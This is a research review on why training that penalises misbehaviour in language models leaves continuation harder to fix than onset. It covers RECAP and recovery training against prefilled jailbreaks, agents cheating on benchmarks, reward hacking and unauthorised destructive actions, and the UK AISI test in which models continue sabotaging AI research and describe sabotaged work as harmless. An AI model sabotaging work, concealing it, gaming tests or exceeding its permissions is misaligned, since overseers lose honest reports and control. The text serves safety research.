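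Xiaomi applies segment penalties to malformed tool calls and formatting errors. In attempts that score below their group's average, the offending tokens get a larger penalty, and the other tokens get a smaller one to compensate. In attempts that score above average, the offending tokens are left out of the update, so the error is neither rewarded nor penalised. This rule would work poorly for special cases, because their purpose is to make the attempt succeed. To make them less likely, a developer would have to penalise the offending segment in successful attempts as well.

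Dividing a single final score among segments differs from penalising each offence. *ForkGRPO* (2026), which concerns language models that generate text by diffusion, credits each segment with the change it makes to the expected final score. This avoids punishing useful segments of failed answers or rewarding the roughly 1–5% of segments in successful answers that made success less likely. But these credits are the same kind of change as h_t − h_{t−1}, so any segment after the score is settled gets zero credit. Dividing the score more accurately therefore reduces noise but doesn't move the harm horizon.

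#### When to stop penalising

If later tokens can't change the score, a developer could also leave them out of the penalty. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for robots, using much the same mathematics as Young. A robot that drops a hammer may spend the rest of its time trying to pick it up again, and an ordinary penalty for failure discourages those attempts as much as the drop. The paper proves that once failure is certain, removing the penalty from later actions leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make gradient estimates less noisy.

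In practice, their method uses a model to find, in videos of failed attempts, the last visible error from which the robot didn't recover. The penalty covers everything up to that error and nothing after it. On seven simulated tasks, average success was 68.6%, compared with 65.0% when the penalty covered the whole attempt. On the hammer task, success was 81.3%, compared with 74.2% when the penalty covered the whole attempt. Reducing every failure penalty by the same proportion gave 77.7% on that task, and cutting the penalty off at random points gave 71.9%.

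With 256 test episodes per task, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The proof also doesn't fully cover the method, because it requires a decision based only on what has happened so far, but the model is given the whole video. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and derive limits on the resulting bias.

Stopping the penalty in this way protects recovery attempts from accidental punishment, but it doesn't make recovery more likely on average. To do that, the score must still depend on what the model does after it has started. This is possible even if the first step can't be undone. If an agent has already sent one confidential file to an outsider, a monitor can still penalise it for each further file, so that stopping after the first scores better than sending the rest.

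## What reinforcement learning did to continuation in a direct comparison

Saturation should keep a penalty from lowering a confident continuation, but shared weights could lower it anyway, so theory doesn't settle how much it changes. Measuring this requires testing the same model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, with and without an unsafe prefix. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Its main subject is RECAP, a training method that starts some training samples partway through harmful reasoning. The first scores to compare are those of the baseline for RECAP, which was trained on the same prompts without prefixes.

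DeepSeek trained the two open models, DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. They reason well but often comply with harmful requests. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse and 3,000 maths problems. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt. IBM's Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, scored the answers to harmful requests. A Llama model scored whether the answers to harmless requests gave help, and correct maths answers earned reward. The safety reward depended only on the final answer. An unsafe answer scored lower than a safe one to the same request, so training made it less likely, much as a penalty would.

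Peng and colleagues tested with the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. In the prefixed version, each chain of thought began with 200 words of reasoning from DSQwen-1.5B, a small related model whose own answers were safe only 14% of the time. The scores are averages over three runs. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model and test | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Fall in log-odds of an unsafe answer |
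|---|---|---|---|
| DSLlama-8B, no prefix | 57.83% | 96.81% | 3.10 |
| DSLlama-8B, unsafe prefix | 45.05% | 79.23% | 1.54 |
| DSQwen-14B, no prefix | 68.69% | 99.04% | 3.85 |
| DSQwen-14B, unsafe prefix | 49.20% | 80.51% | 1.45 |

Reinforcement learning lowered continuation, but less than it lowered starting. The log-odds of an unsafe answer fell 50% as much with a prefix as without one for DSLlama-8B, and 38% as much for DSQwen-14B. After training, DSQwen-14B answered about 1 in 100 requests unsafely when it reasoned from the beginning, and about 1 in 5 when it continued a prefix.

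The ratio was fairly stable in the other baseline runs with DSLlama-8B. It was 0.62 with a yes-or-no safety reward, 0.50 with GRPO in place of DAPO, and 0.50 without maths problems in the training set. These runs make it less likely that the gap came from one reward design or from mixing safety with maths. All of them still included a reward for helping with harmless requests, which could work against recovery.

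Peng and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same 5,000 prompts. With the prefix, it lowered the log-odds of an unsafe answer by 0.50 for DSLlama-8B and 0.40 for DSQwen-14B, about a third as much as reinforcement learning did. Without the prefix, it lowered them by 0.70 and 0.98. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced continuation much more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also reduced unsafe answers much more when there was no prefix, and a gap remained between the results with and without the prefix.

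### How far to trust the ratio

The score without a prefix is again the total unsafe rate, which depends on both onset and continuation. Assuming the models continue their own unsafe starts as often as the supplied ones, we can estimate onset by dividing the total by the prefixed rate. Estimated onset falls from 77% to 15% for DSLlama-8B and from 62% to 5% for DSQwen-14B. In log-odds, continuation then moved 0.53 and 0.42 times as far as onset, respectively, so the correction is small.

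The ratio for DSQwen-14B is based on only about three unsafe answers per run, since the model's safety score was 99.04% on 313 requests. With so few, sampling error means the fall could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.4, which puts the ratio between 0.27 and 0.52.

The larger uncertainty comes from the prefixes. Another model wrote them, so, like other foreign text, they could make continuation look too low or too high. If the trained checkpoints reacted to them more strongly than the original models did, the true fall in continuation would be smaller than 1.5. The experiment also had no copy trained for the same length of time without the safety reward.

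The result also doesn't match the two-step model, although both suggest that continuation is hard to reduce. By the estimates above, continuation began at 55% and 51%, so it was less saturated than onset and should have fallen faster. The two-step model predicts that by the time onset reached its final value, the probability of continuation would be about 1% for DSLlama-8B and 2% for DSQwen-14B. In the prefixed tests, it was about 20% for both. Averaging is one plausible reason for the gap. A rate of 55% across 313 requests could mean that the model almost always continues on some requests and almost always recovers on others, and the gradient is small in both cases. The training samples also contained the models' own starts, which may have had little in common with the test prefixes.

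### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A second team, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), repeated the baseline with different settings in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the same DSQwen-14B model and a new one, DS-Qwen3-8B, also from DeepSeek. They used 2,000 prompts and rewarded only the final answer. Their test prefixes were shorter, with a fixed opening sentence followed by 100 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

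After a prefix, safe answers rose from 87.9% to 99.8% for the 8B model and from 53.7% to 92.7% for the 14B model. Without a prefix, they rose from 79.8% to 99.2% and from 64.0% to 96.6%. The log-odds of an unsafe answer fell by 4.2 and 2.4 with a prefix, and by 3.4 and 2.8 without one. Continuation thus fell about as far as the total, which seems to contradict the ratio of one half. But the prefixed test used StrongREJECT, while the test without prefixes used different requests from the same source as the harmful training prompts, so these figures don't give a reliable ratio. They show that a large fall in continuation is possible without any prefixes in training.

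Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning between the prefix and the answer contained at least one sentence that recognised the harm and used this to refuse or change course. For the 8B model, the share of prefixed responses with such a sentence was 52.4% before training and 51.8% afterwards, while nearly all the final answers became safe. Some reasoning is harmless without such a sentence, so they also measured how often the reasoning and the answer differed in safety, counting harmless reasoning as safe. They differed in 33.2% of responses before training and 35.5% afterwards. Since almost every answer was safe after training, nearly all of the 35.5% must be unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer.

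This makes sense because the reward did not favour earlier recovery. The model earned full reward for a safe answer even if it planned something harmful until the last line of its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the 8B model was much less likely to continue to a harmful answer, but about as likely as before to continue reasoning without objecting. A coding agent trained in the same way might plan a special case at length and then leave it out of the code.

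The 14B model's reasoning did improve, even though training did not reward it. The share of reasoning that contained an objection rose from 32.9% to 53.7% after a prefix and from 33.8% to 81.6% without one, so the model again changed less after a prefix. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar split for the standard algorithms PPO and GRPO, which made final answers safe but left the reasoning unsafe.

When Zhou and colleagues moved half the reward to the reasoning, with more credit for recognising harm early, the share of responses with an objection after a prefix reached 62.9% for the 8B model and 76.4% for the 14B model. The share of safe final answers was lower than with the answer-only reward, at 92.1% for the 8B model and 90.2% for the 14B model.

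### Adding unsafe prefixes to training

RECAP starts some training samples partway through the reasoning. For half of the harmful requests, the model receives the first 500 words of an unsafe chain of thought and writes the rest. Peng and colleagues took this reasoning from DSQwen-7B, sampling five candidates per request and keeping one that a safety classifier flagged. They did the same for harmless requests, using prefixes that argued for an unnecessary refusal. The maths problems had no prefixes.

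The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the loss covers only the tokens after the prefix, so training never directly changes the probability of the unsafe words in the prefix. In the two-step model, coverage is complete on these samples because every one reaches the point where the model must either continue or recover.

With a prefix, safe answers reached 98.70% for DSLlama-8B and 98.08% for DSQwen-14B, about 18 to 19 percentage points above the baseline. The log-odds of an unsafe answer fell by 4.5 and 4.0 relative to the original models, roughly three times the drop under ordinary DAPO. The test prefixes came from a different model than the training prefixes, so the improvement wasn't limited to prefixes from the model used in training.

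RECAP also outperformed the baseline on two harder tests. In the first, harmful text replaced the whole chain of thought and the model had to answer immediately. The two baseline models gave safe answers 70.3% and 73.5% of the time, and the corresponding RECAP models 98.1% and 96.5%. In the second, an attacker let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far and inserted the unsafe prefix again. After three rounds, DSLlama-8B scored 69.7% with ordinary training and 97.4% with RECAP.

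RECAP seems to teach a model more than how to detect where a prefix ends. Only 31% of the first moments of self-reflection came in the first quarter of the reasoning that the model wrote after the prefix, and 12% came in the last quarter. The RECAP model also reconsidered its reasoning without any prefix. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised by role play or other framing, it did so in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the baseline. The share of safe answers on this set rose from 72.90% to 88.75% for DSLlama-8B and from 77.60% to 91.65% for DSQwen-14B.

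### How many prefixes, how long and from where

Peng and colleagues tested variations of the method on DSLlama-8B, leaving out the maths problems and using prefixes only on harmful requests. The first four columns of results show the percentage of safe answers. The last shows the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

| Harmful requests with a prefix | StrongREJECT, unsafe prefix | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress jailbreaks | XSTest |
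|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 99.4 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 98.7 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 99.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| All | 97.4 | 98.7 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |

Recovery after a prefix improved with each increase in the share of harmful requests that had one, but safety on the two sets of jailbreaks fell when every harmful request had a prefix. Peng and colleagues conclude that this model had not learned to start reasoning safely by itself. The loss explains why, because if it covers only the text after a prefix and every harmful request has one, the model's own opening words on those requests contribute no gradient. Onset can then change only through weights it shares with later text or with responses to harmless requests.

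The harm was limited, since the model still did much better on both sets than the one trained without prefixes. That doesn't prove it had learned to begin safely, because a model that reliably recovers from unsafe starts can score well however it begins. On StrongREJECT, it gave unsafe answers after only 2.6% of the prefixes. Even if it had started unsafe reasoning as often as the original model, in an estimated 77% of responses, its total unsafe rate would have been about 2.0%. The measured rate was 1.3%, which is lower by about two answers.

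Safety after a prefix rose from 93.0% with 100-word prefixes to 98.4% with 500-word prefixes, then fell to 97.1% at 700 words. Helpful answers on XSTest also fell at 700 words, from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The content of the training prefixes mattered more than their length. A model trained with prefixes of safe reasoning about harmful requests gave safe answers only 71.9% of the time when tested without a prefix and 57.8% when tested with an unsafe one. A model trained without prefixes did so 97.4% and 82.4% of the time. A model given the start of a refusal already finishes it well, and DAPO discards prompts on which every answer scores high, so there was little left to learn from.

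Results in maths support this explanation. *DenoiseRL* (2026) reports that training from wrong openings improved accuracy over standard GRPO, whereas adding only correct openings lowered it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 2,147 problems that a model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Kim and colleagues then took the model's rare failures and cut each at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. Training from these prefixes raised the average to 44.5%.

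A developer whose model now almost never starts a behaviour is in a similar position. Using the model's own failures also avoids some of the problems with text it didn't write. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies this idea to safety by storing unsafe reasoning that the model wrote during training and starting later samples from it. In maths, however, the models that Kim and colleagues trained benefited less from correct openings than the comparison models did. Training a model to rely less on what it has already written may make it rely less on good work too.

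### Transfer through shared weights

The RECAP scores without a prefix can't show whether the behaviour became less likely to start or the models became better at recovering from it. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the openings directly in a maths study, *Reuse your FLOPs*. They trained models to complete partial solutions to very hard problems, again with no loss on the prefix. Even when all the training samples had a prefix, accuracy rose on problems without one. It improved first on problems with prefixes about as long as those in training, then on those with shorter prefixes, and finally on those with none. When all the training prefixes were very long, this took many more training steps.

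Setlur and colleagues then used keywords to track the model's strategies on two problems. On one of them, the model initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in almost 90% of its responses to versions with a prefix, because many of the prefixes mentioned it. Training made the model replace that strategy with one it had used less than 2% of the time. The same shift appeared early in its responses to the problem without a prefix, a part of the response it had never been trained on. Training after a prefix can therefore change how a model begins its response, although two problems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

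In a further test, they trained a model to solve one problem with a different problem and its solution already in the context. They then tested it on each problem alone. When the two problems called for the same strategy, the model solved the trained problem in at least one of four attempts 63% of the time, and the other problem 60% of the time. After ordinary training on the first problem, the model reached only 18% on it and improved little on the second. When the problems were unrelated, the extra context brought no such gain. This fits the earlier suggestion that transfer depends on how similarly a network represents two situations.

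These experiments show transfer from later text to the opening. A penalty on ordinary samples would need transfer in the other direction, from starting a behaviour to continuing it, and the evidence for that is less direct. One hint comes from DS-Qwen3-8B, which already answered 99.4% of the StrongREJECT requests safely without a prefix before training. Training on other harmful requests still cut its unsafe rate on StrongREJECT after a prefix from 12.1% to 0.2%, so something it learned carried over to continuations. But the training samples probably included some unsafe starts and recoveries, so we can't attribute the change only to what the model learned about starting.

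### Agent errors and reward hacking

Harmful requests are unusual because a model can refuse them in one sentence. For ordinary mistakes by agents, reinforcement learning seems to have the opposite effect. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on coding and on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Both versions chose their next action from the same situations, 16 times each.

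Training improved the model's recovery from errors without improving its typical next step. In ordinary situations, the trained model chose a better action than the original model in only 46.8% of coding cases and 42.8% of game cases. When the experimenters inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From these error states, the trained model went on to succeed in 38.5% of coding tasks, up from 22.9%, and in 51.3% of games, up from 38.6%.

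Coverage and reward could both explain the difference. An agent that is still learning a task makes mistakes throughout training, so it gets plenty of practice at recovering, and it usually fails if it doesn't recover. An agent whose special case passes the tests has no such reason to turn back unless it is penalised. The penalty also makes the agent rarely start one, so it gets little practice at turning back. The study therefore shows that recovery can improve more than onset under favourable conditions, but it isn't evidence about penalised misconduct.

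For reward hacking, one paper tested penalties and another measured continuation, but neither measured how penalties affect continuation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested penalties on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat during supervised fine-tuning. Larger penalties cut its total cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training task and from 14% to 3% on another. These rates don't distinguish starting a hack from finishing it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied what models did after a first hack in runs of ten Wordle games, where they could find the hidden solution and kept their memory between games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. But the trick was then in its memory, so it could repeat the hack without searching again, and the experiment didn't compare models before and after a penalty.

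## Agents placed in the middle of misconduct

A chat model usually either refuses a harmful request or begins to comply in its first sentence, but an agent can work for a long time before it does anything wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that models in the Wordle runs often won and lost several games before they found and used the hidden solution. To measure onset in an agent, researchers therefore first have to decide which step counts as the beginning of the misconduct.

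### Where an agent's misconduct begins

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied when agents cheat on benchmarks. The researchers selected 456 of more than 31,000 public runs, and three annotators reviewed each selected run. In 314 of these, the agent tried to exploit the test environment instead of doing the task, and in many it did so more than once. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Some of the exploits were deliberately elicited, so the sample can't show how common cheating is, and exploits that weren't elicited may come at somewhat different points in a run.

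At that pace, an agent on a 100-step task does about 60 steps of ordinary work before it first tries to cheat. A penalty could therefore make cheating much rarer without changing the first tokens of the run.

The annotators also marked several stages within each exploit, including scouting, preparation, the first attempt and the first success. In one run, the agent had to work out which records in a dataset referred to the same entity. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. One workable rule is to place onset at the first action that has no honest purpose in the task. In this run, that would be the download, because searching the web can be honest work.

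Stopping is just as hard to define. In another run, the agent abandoned an attempt to tamper with stored build files, but it also used an exploit to switch off a check on its work. A test that looked only at the build files would have counted this run as a recovery.

When an agent starts misbehaving also depends on when the task gives it a reason to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which has agents work through chains of linked steps, reports that cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately in chains of up to four, and jumped at five. Agents can check their own work on the first four steps, but the fifth is the first to involve hidden data or a grader that recalculates the result.

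An agent has many chances to start misconduct during a task, so the probability that it starts at some point can be high even if the probability at each step is tiny. An agent that starts a special case with probability 0.2% at each step will start one in about 18% of 100-step tasks.

This complicates the two-step model of training, which gave onset a single logit. Suppose the agent finishes 90% of the special cases it starts. If all 100 opportunities share one onset logit, a penalty at first lowers that logit about nine times as fast as the continuation logit. If each opportunity has its own onset logit, the continuation logit falls about eleven times as fast as any of them. Real networks presumably lie in between, so the two-step model is even less reliable for long tasks than for short answers.

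### The sabotage continuation test

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a test that starts agents in the middle of misconduct. Kirk and colleagues had four Claude models play a research agent inside an AI company. Their 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. An agent could sabotage the research by deliberately doing it badly.

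Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the set-up in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. A second language model plays the user and makes up the output of the agent's tools. If the agent refuses or suspects a test, the second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Kirk and colleagues built on this approach and ran the agents inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

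The researchers first gave the agents ordinary tasks and found no sabotage. A judge model flagged a few runs, but human reviewers attributed the flags to the judge's mistakes.

For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic histories in which an agent had begun to sabotage its research. The researchers cut these histories at various points and had the tested model take over from there, with the earlier text presented as its own reasoning and actions. They assessed whether the model pointed out and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

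If each scenario ran once without a supplied history, zero cases in 297 would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of starting sabotage at about 1%. In that case, Mythos Preview was probably several times more likely to continue sabotage than to start it. The test found no difference between starting and continuing for Opus 4.7.

The remaining 93% of Mythos Preview's runs may not all have been recoveries, because an agent can add no further sabotage but leave the earlier damage in place and tell nobody. Stopping can be enough when the agent has only half-written a special case, but if it has already corrupted research, someone still has to repair the damage or learn about it.

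These results show a gap between onset and continuation, but they can't show what effect any penalty had, because the test didn't include versions of the models from before training. Mythos Preview may never have been penalised for sabotage. Even a model never trained against sabotage would probably show some gap, because the supplied history adds an intention that the ordinary tasks lack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Mythos Preview provides the closest thing to a comparison over time. An earlier checkpoint continued sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, a fall of about 0.6 in log-odds. The card doesn't link the fall to any particular training, so we can't attribute it to a penalty.

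Anthropic said it was disappointed by how susceptible the model was to this kind of prefilled text, but called the weakness fairly narrow. It had seen improvement on prefilled text that tries to elicit conventional misuse, such as help with weapons. A model can thus get better at recovering from one kind of misconduct while remaining worse than its predecessors at recovering from another, so results on harmful requests may not carry over to agents.

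### Later models and a revised test

The institute repeated the test on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the May results, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the June results. The table shows how often each model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | | |
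| Mythos Preview | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | | 1% | 1% |
| Mythos 5 | | | 14% |

In June, the institute tested the released versions of the older models and used new methods to make the scenarios more realistic. Either change could explain why Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%, so only figures from the same month are comparable. In June, Mythos 5 continued sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview and fourteen times as often as the two Opus models.

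Like Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 never sabotaged research without a supplied history, so a developer who tested only for spontaneous sabotage would have seen no difference between the two models.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for runs in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. Mythos Preview did this in 65% of the runs where it actively continued the sabotage and the supplied history included reasoning about it, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June the figures were 69% for Mythos 5, 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. These Opus percentages come from very few runs, since those models continued only 1% of the time. A judge who saw only the final report would miss many of the Mythos models' continuations.

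### Whether the models noticed

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the continuation runs described in the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test 2.2% of the time, Opus 4.6 0.5% and Sonnet 4.6 3.9%. But when asked directly, they distinguished real work sessions from versions recreated with the continuation test's method with 74%, 80% and 68% accuracy, respectively.

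Opus 4.7's 0% continuation rate could partly reflect caution during a test, because it voiced suspicion that it was being tested unusually often in the tests without a supplied history. But it voiced suspicion in only 3.4% of continuation runs, and it continued only 1% of the time in June, when the new methods had made such remarks rare in all the models. Mythos 5 was the best of the June models at identifying test transcripts when asked, with 84% accuracy, yet it continued sabotage most often. Skill at recognising tests therefore doesn't explain the differences between models, although unspoken suspicion could still lower all the rates.

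The four models tested in April showed little sign of realising that they hadn't written the supplied history, but agents don't reliably recognise their own work. In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues asked models who had written the earlier steps of coding tasks. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the runs, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. An agent that denies writing a sabotaged history may therefore be reacting to the bad outcome rather than to an unfamiliar style.

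### Cutting just before the act

Researchers can also measure onset in agents by starting them from a prefix of a recorded session. Anthropic searched its employees' Claude Code sessions for destructive actions that nobody had authorised, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut each session just before the action and had models choose what to do next. The misconduct hasn't begun at that point, so the test measures the probability of onset in a situation that has already led to misconduct once.

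In the test for Mythos Preview, each model chose one action at a point where a model had previously acted destructively. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each acted destructively less than half the time. In the June version, models took up to eight actions. Another model simulated most of the tool output from a written description of each session, but commands to read a file returned the real file if the original session had used it. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview and more likely than Opus 4.8.

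The choice of sessions can bias such comparisons. Anthropic found that models acted destructively more often when continuing sessions they had written themselves, and attributed this to selection. Suppose a model acts destructively 50% of the time in half of situations and 2% of the time in the rest, which averages 26%. About 96% of its destructive sessions will come from the first kind of situation, so when it continues them it will act destructively again about 48% of the time. A second model with the same average, but prone to destructive actions in different situations, would score about 26% on the same sessions and look much safer.

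A test of a penalty can have the same bias. If all the prefixes come from runs in which the old checkpoint finished the misconduct, they overrepresent situations where that checkpoint was likely to finish. The new checkpoint may then score lower even if its average hasn't changed. Anthropic reduced the bias by taking sessions from several models and averaging the results. To measure continuation, an experimenter can also keep every run in which the old checkpoint started the misconduct, whether or not it finished.

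### Testing reward hacking in the same way

EleutherAI used forced prefixes to test whether models continue cheating in single programming answers. A test on long tasks could restart each run from two points, just before the first dishonest action and just after it. Checkpoints from before and after a penalty would continue the run from each point. Comparing them at the first point would show whether the penalty made the agent less likely to start acting dishonestly in situations where it had done so before. Comparing them at the second would show whether the penalty made it less likely to continue. The stages that Zheng and colleagues marked would suit this test well.

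The environment has to match the history at each cut. If the history includes an edit to a test file, the file must contain that edit, or the agent may notice the mismatch and change course. Simulated tools can return results consistent with the history, as in the sabotage test. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded actions of cheating agents in a working environment for another purpose, and the same technique could recreate the files as they were at the cut.

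The judge also needs more than the transcript. When a language model was given only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, it identified cheating with 36% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' system, which used records of what had changed in the environment and how the score was produced, reached 96% accuracy on the runs where it gave a verdict.

Such a test should also separate willingness to cheat from knowledge of how to cheat, which the Wordle runs couldn't do. In a control history, the agent could find the hidden file and leave it unread. If agents cheated about as often after this history as after a history of cheating, knowing where the file was would explain most of the repetition.

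## Training that starts inside the behaviour

A developer can also use the prefixes from a continuation test to train the model. RECAP did this with reinforcement learning, starting some samples partway through unsafe reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, the developer also supplies the recovery for the model to imitate.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model learned to give the refusal straight after the request. The other half of the time, the first k tokens of the harmful answer came in between, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. The loss on these examples was

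−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

The training loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The training data also includes harmless instructions, with answers the same model wrote before this training, to protect its ordinary behaviour.

Applying the method to the finished Llama-2 chat model cut its unsafe rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when answers were prefilled with 5 harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Both drops exceed 3 in log-odds. On harmful answers, divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens, where it had been low. The retrained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5% in a test of general helpfulness.

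Any further safety training might have helped, so the fair comparison is with a copy of the model trained on the same refusals without harmful openings. Xie and colleagues made this comparison on four models, using openings of 20 to 25 tokens. The table shows how often the models responded unsafely after a prefilled harmful opening.

| Model | Before | Plain refusals | Refusals after harmful openings |
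|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Without a prefix, both trained versions of Llama-3 gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. Plain refusal training lowered Llama-2's unsafe rate without a prefix from 0.2% to zero, but made it twice as likely to continue an unsafe answer when given a prefix. The training set also contained 4,000 ordinary conversations, which may have made Llama-2 more compliant once an answer had begun.

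### Longer openings and later insertions

Training a model to recover from one kind of prefix only partly teaches it to recover from others. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama-2 chat on the triplets from Qi and colleagues. The first copy learned plain refusals, the second learned to refuse after 50 harmful tokens at the start of an answer, and the third learned to refuse after 50 harmful tokens inserted into a refusal.

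For the insertions, they tried 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the log-probability of continuing the harmful answer most exceeded that of writing one of four stock refusals. This concentrated training on the insertions that the current model handled worst.

The next table gives the share of test answers with no refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful opening, 50 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Insertion, 50 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
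|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after insertions | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

Training on plain refusals left the unsafe rate between 75% and 84% after harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens. Training on such openings cut the rate sharply but worked less well when the harmful text came later in the answer. Training on insertions closed most of that gap. When tested on openings, it did about as well as training on openings for Llama-2, but worse at every length for Gemma-2-9b, with an unsafe rate of 13.8% against 7.1% after 25 tokens. The inserted text always followed at least one token of a refusal, so models trained this way never practised on an answer that was harmful from its first word.

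The length of the opening also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on 50-token openings, the unsafe rate was 4.2% after 50 tokens and 29.0% after 100. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9b model on 500-token openings. It refused 47% to 61% of the time on four sets of requests, whereas the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training still helped a great deal at 500 tokens, but it was no longer reliable. Agents can write thousands of tokens after a first dishonest step, so a developer would need to train on prefixes that vary widely in length and position.

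### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes a penalty for positions past the harm horizon, where the ordinary score no longer depends on what the model writes. Training takes harmful prefixes from a fixed source and charges the model according to the probability that its next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". Let p₀ be the original model's chance of writing a recovery token after a given prefix, and β the size of the penalty there. In the best model, this chance becomes p*, where

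log-odds(p*) = log-odds(p₀) + β

Suppose the coding agent finishes 95% of the special cases it starts and recovers from the other 5%. With β = 5, the log-odds of recovery rise from −2.9 to 2.1, so the agent recovers from 89% of them and finishes 11%. In the earlier comparison of penalty rules, a penalty for finishing also led to 11%, but only because the agent could still avoid it by stopping. The recovery penalty gives the agent a reason to stop even after it has lost its points for starting.

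The shift is the same size in log-odds for every prefix, but a rare recovery needs a larger shift and takes the model further from where it began. After the prefix, the divergence from the original model is

KL = β · p* − log( 1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^β )

Raising recovery from 5% to 50% takes β = 2.9 and a divergence of 0.8. If the original model recovers once in a million times, reaching 50% takes β = 13.8 and a divergence of 6.2. With β = 5, its recovery rate would rise to only about 0.015%.

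As before, small chances add up over a long answer. With β = 5, the chance of recovery at each position rises from 0.01% to 1.5%, so the chance of recovering at least once in 100 positions rises from 1% to 77%.

The divergence also adds little to the KL term, because it occurs only after a prefix that the model rarely writes. If the coding agent starts a special case in 0.2% of its outputs, a divergence of 2.3 after each start adds only about 0.005 to the average over all its outputs. Young points out that the recovery penalty averages over the supplied prefixes, while the KL term averages over the model's own outputs, so β has a much larger effect on prefixes that the model avoids. If a prefix appears in every training sample but in only 0.2% of the model's outputs, β is effectively 500 times larger.

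The proposal includes no experiments. Its penalty depends only on the next token, so a model could write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer. RECAP avoids this problem by scoring the final answer.

### Searching for the outputs that training misses

Recovery training needs somebody to supply the bad prefixes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes RePULSe, a method that searches for bad outputs automatically. It trains a second model to write low-scoring outputs that the main model might still produce. Each update combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a step that directly lowers the main model's probability of writing these outputs. The second model keeps training too, so the search adapts as the main model changes.

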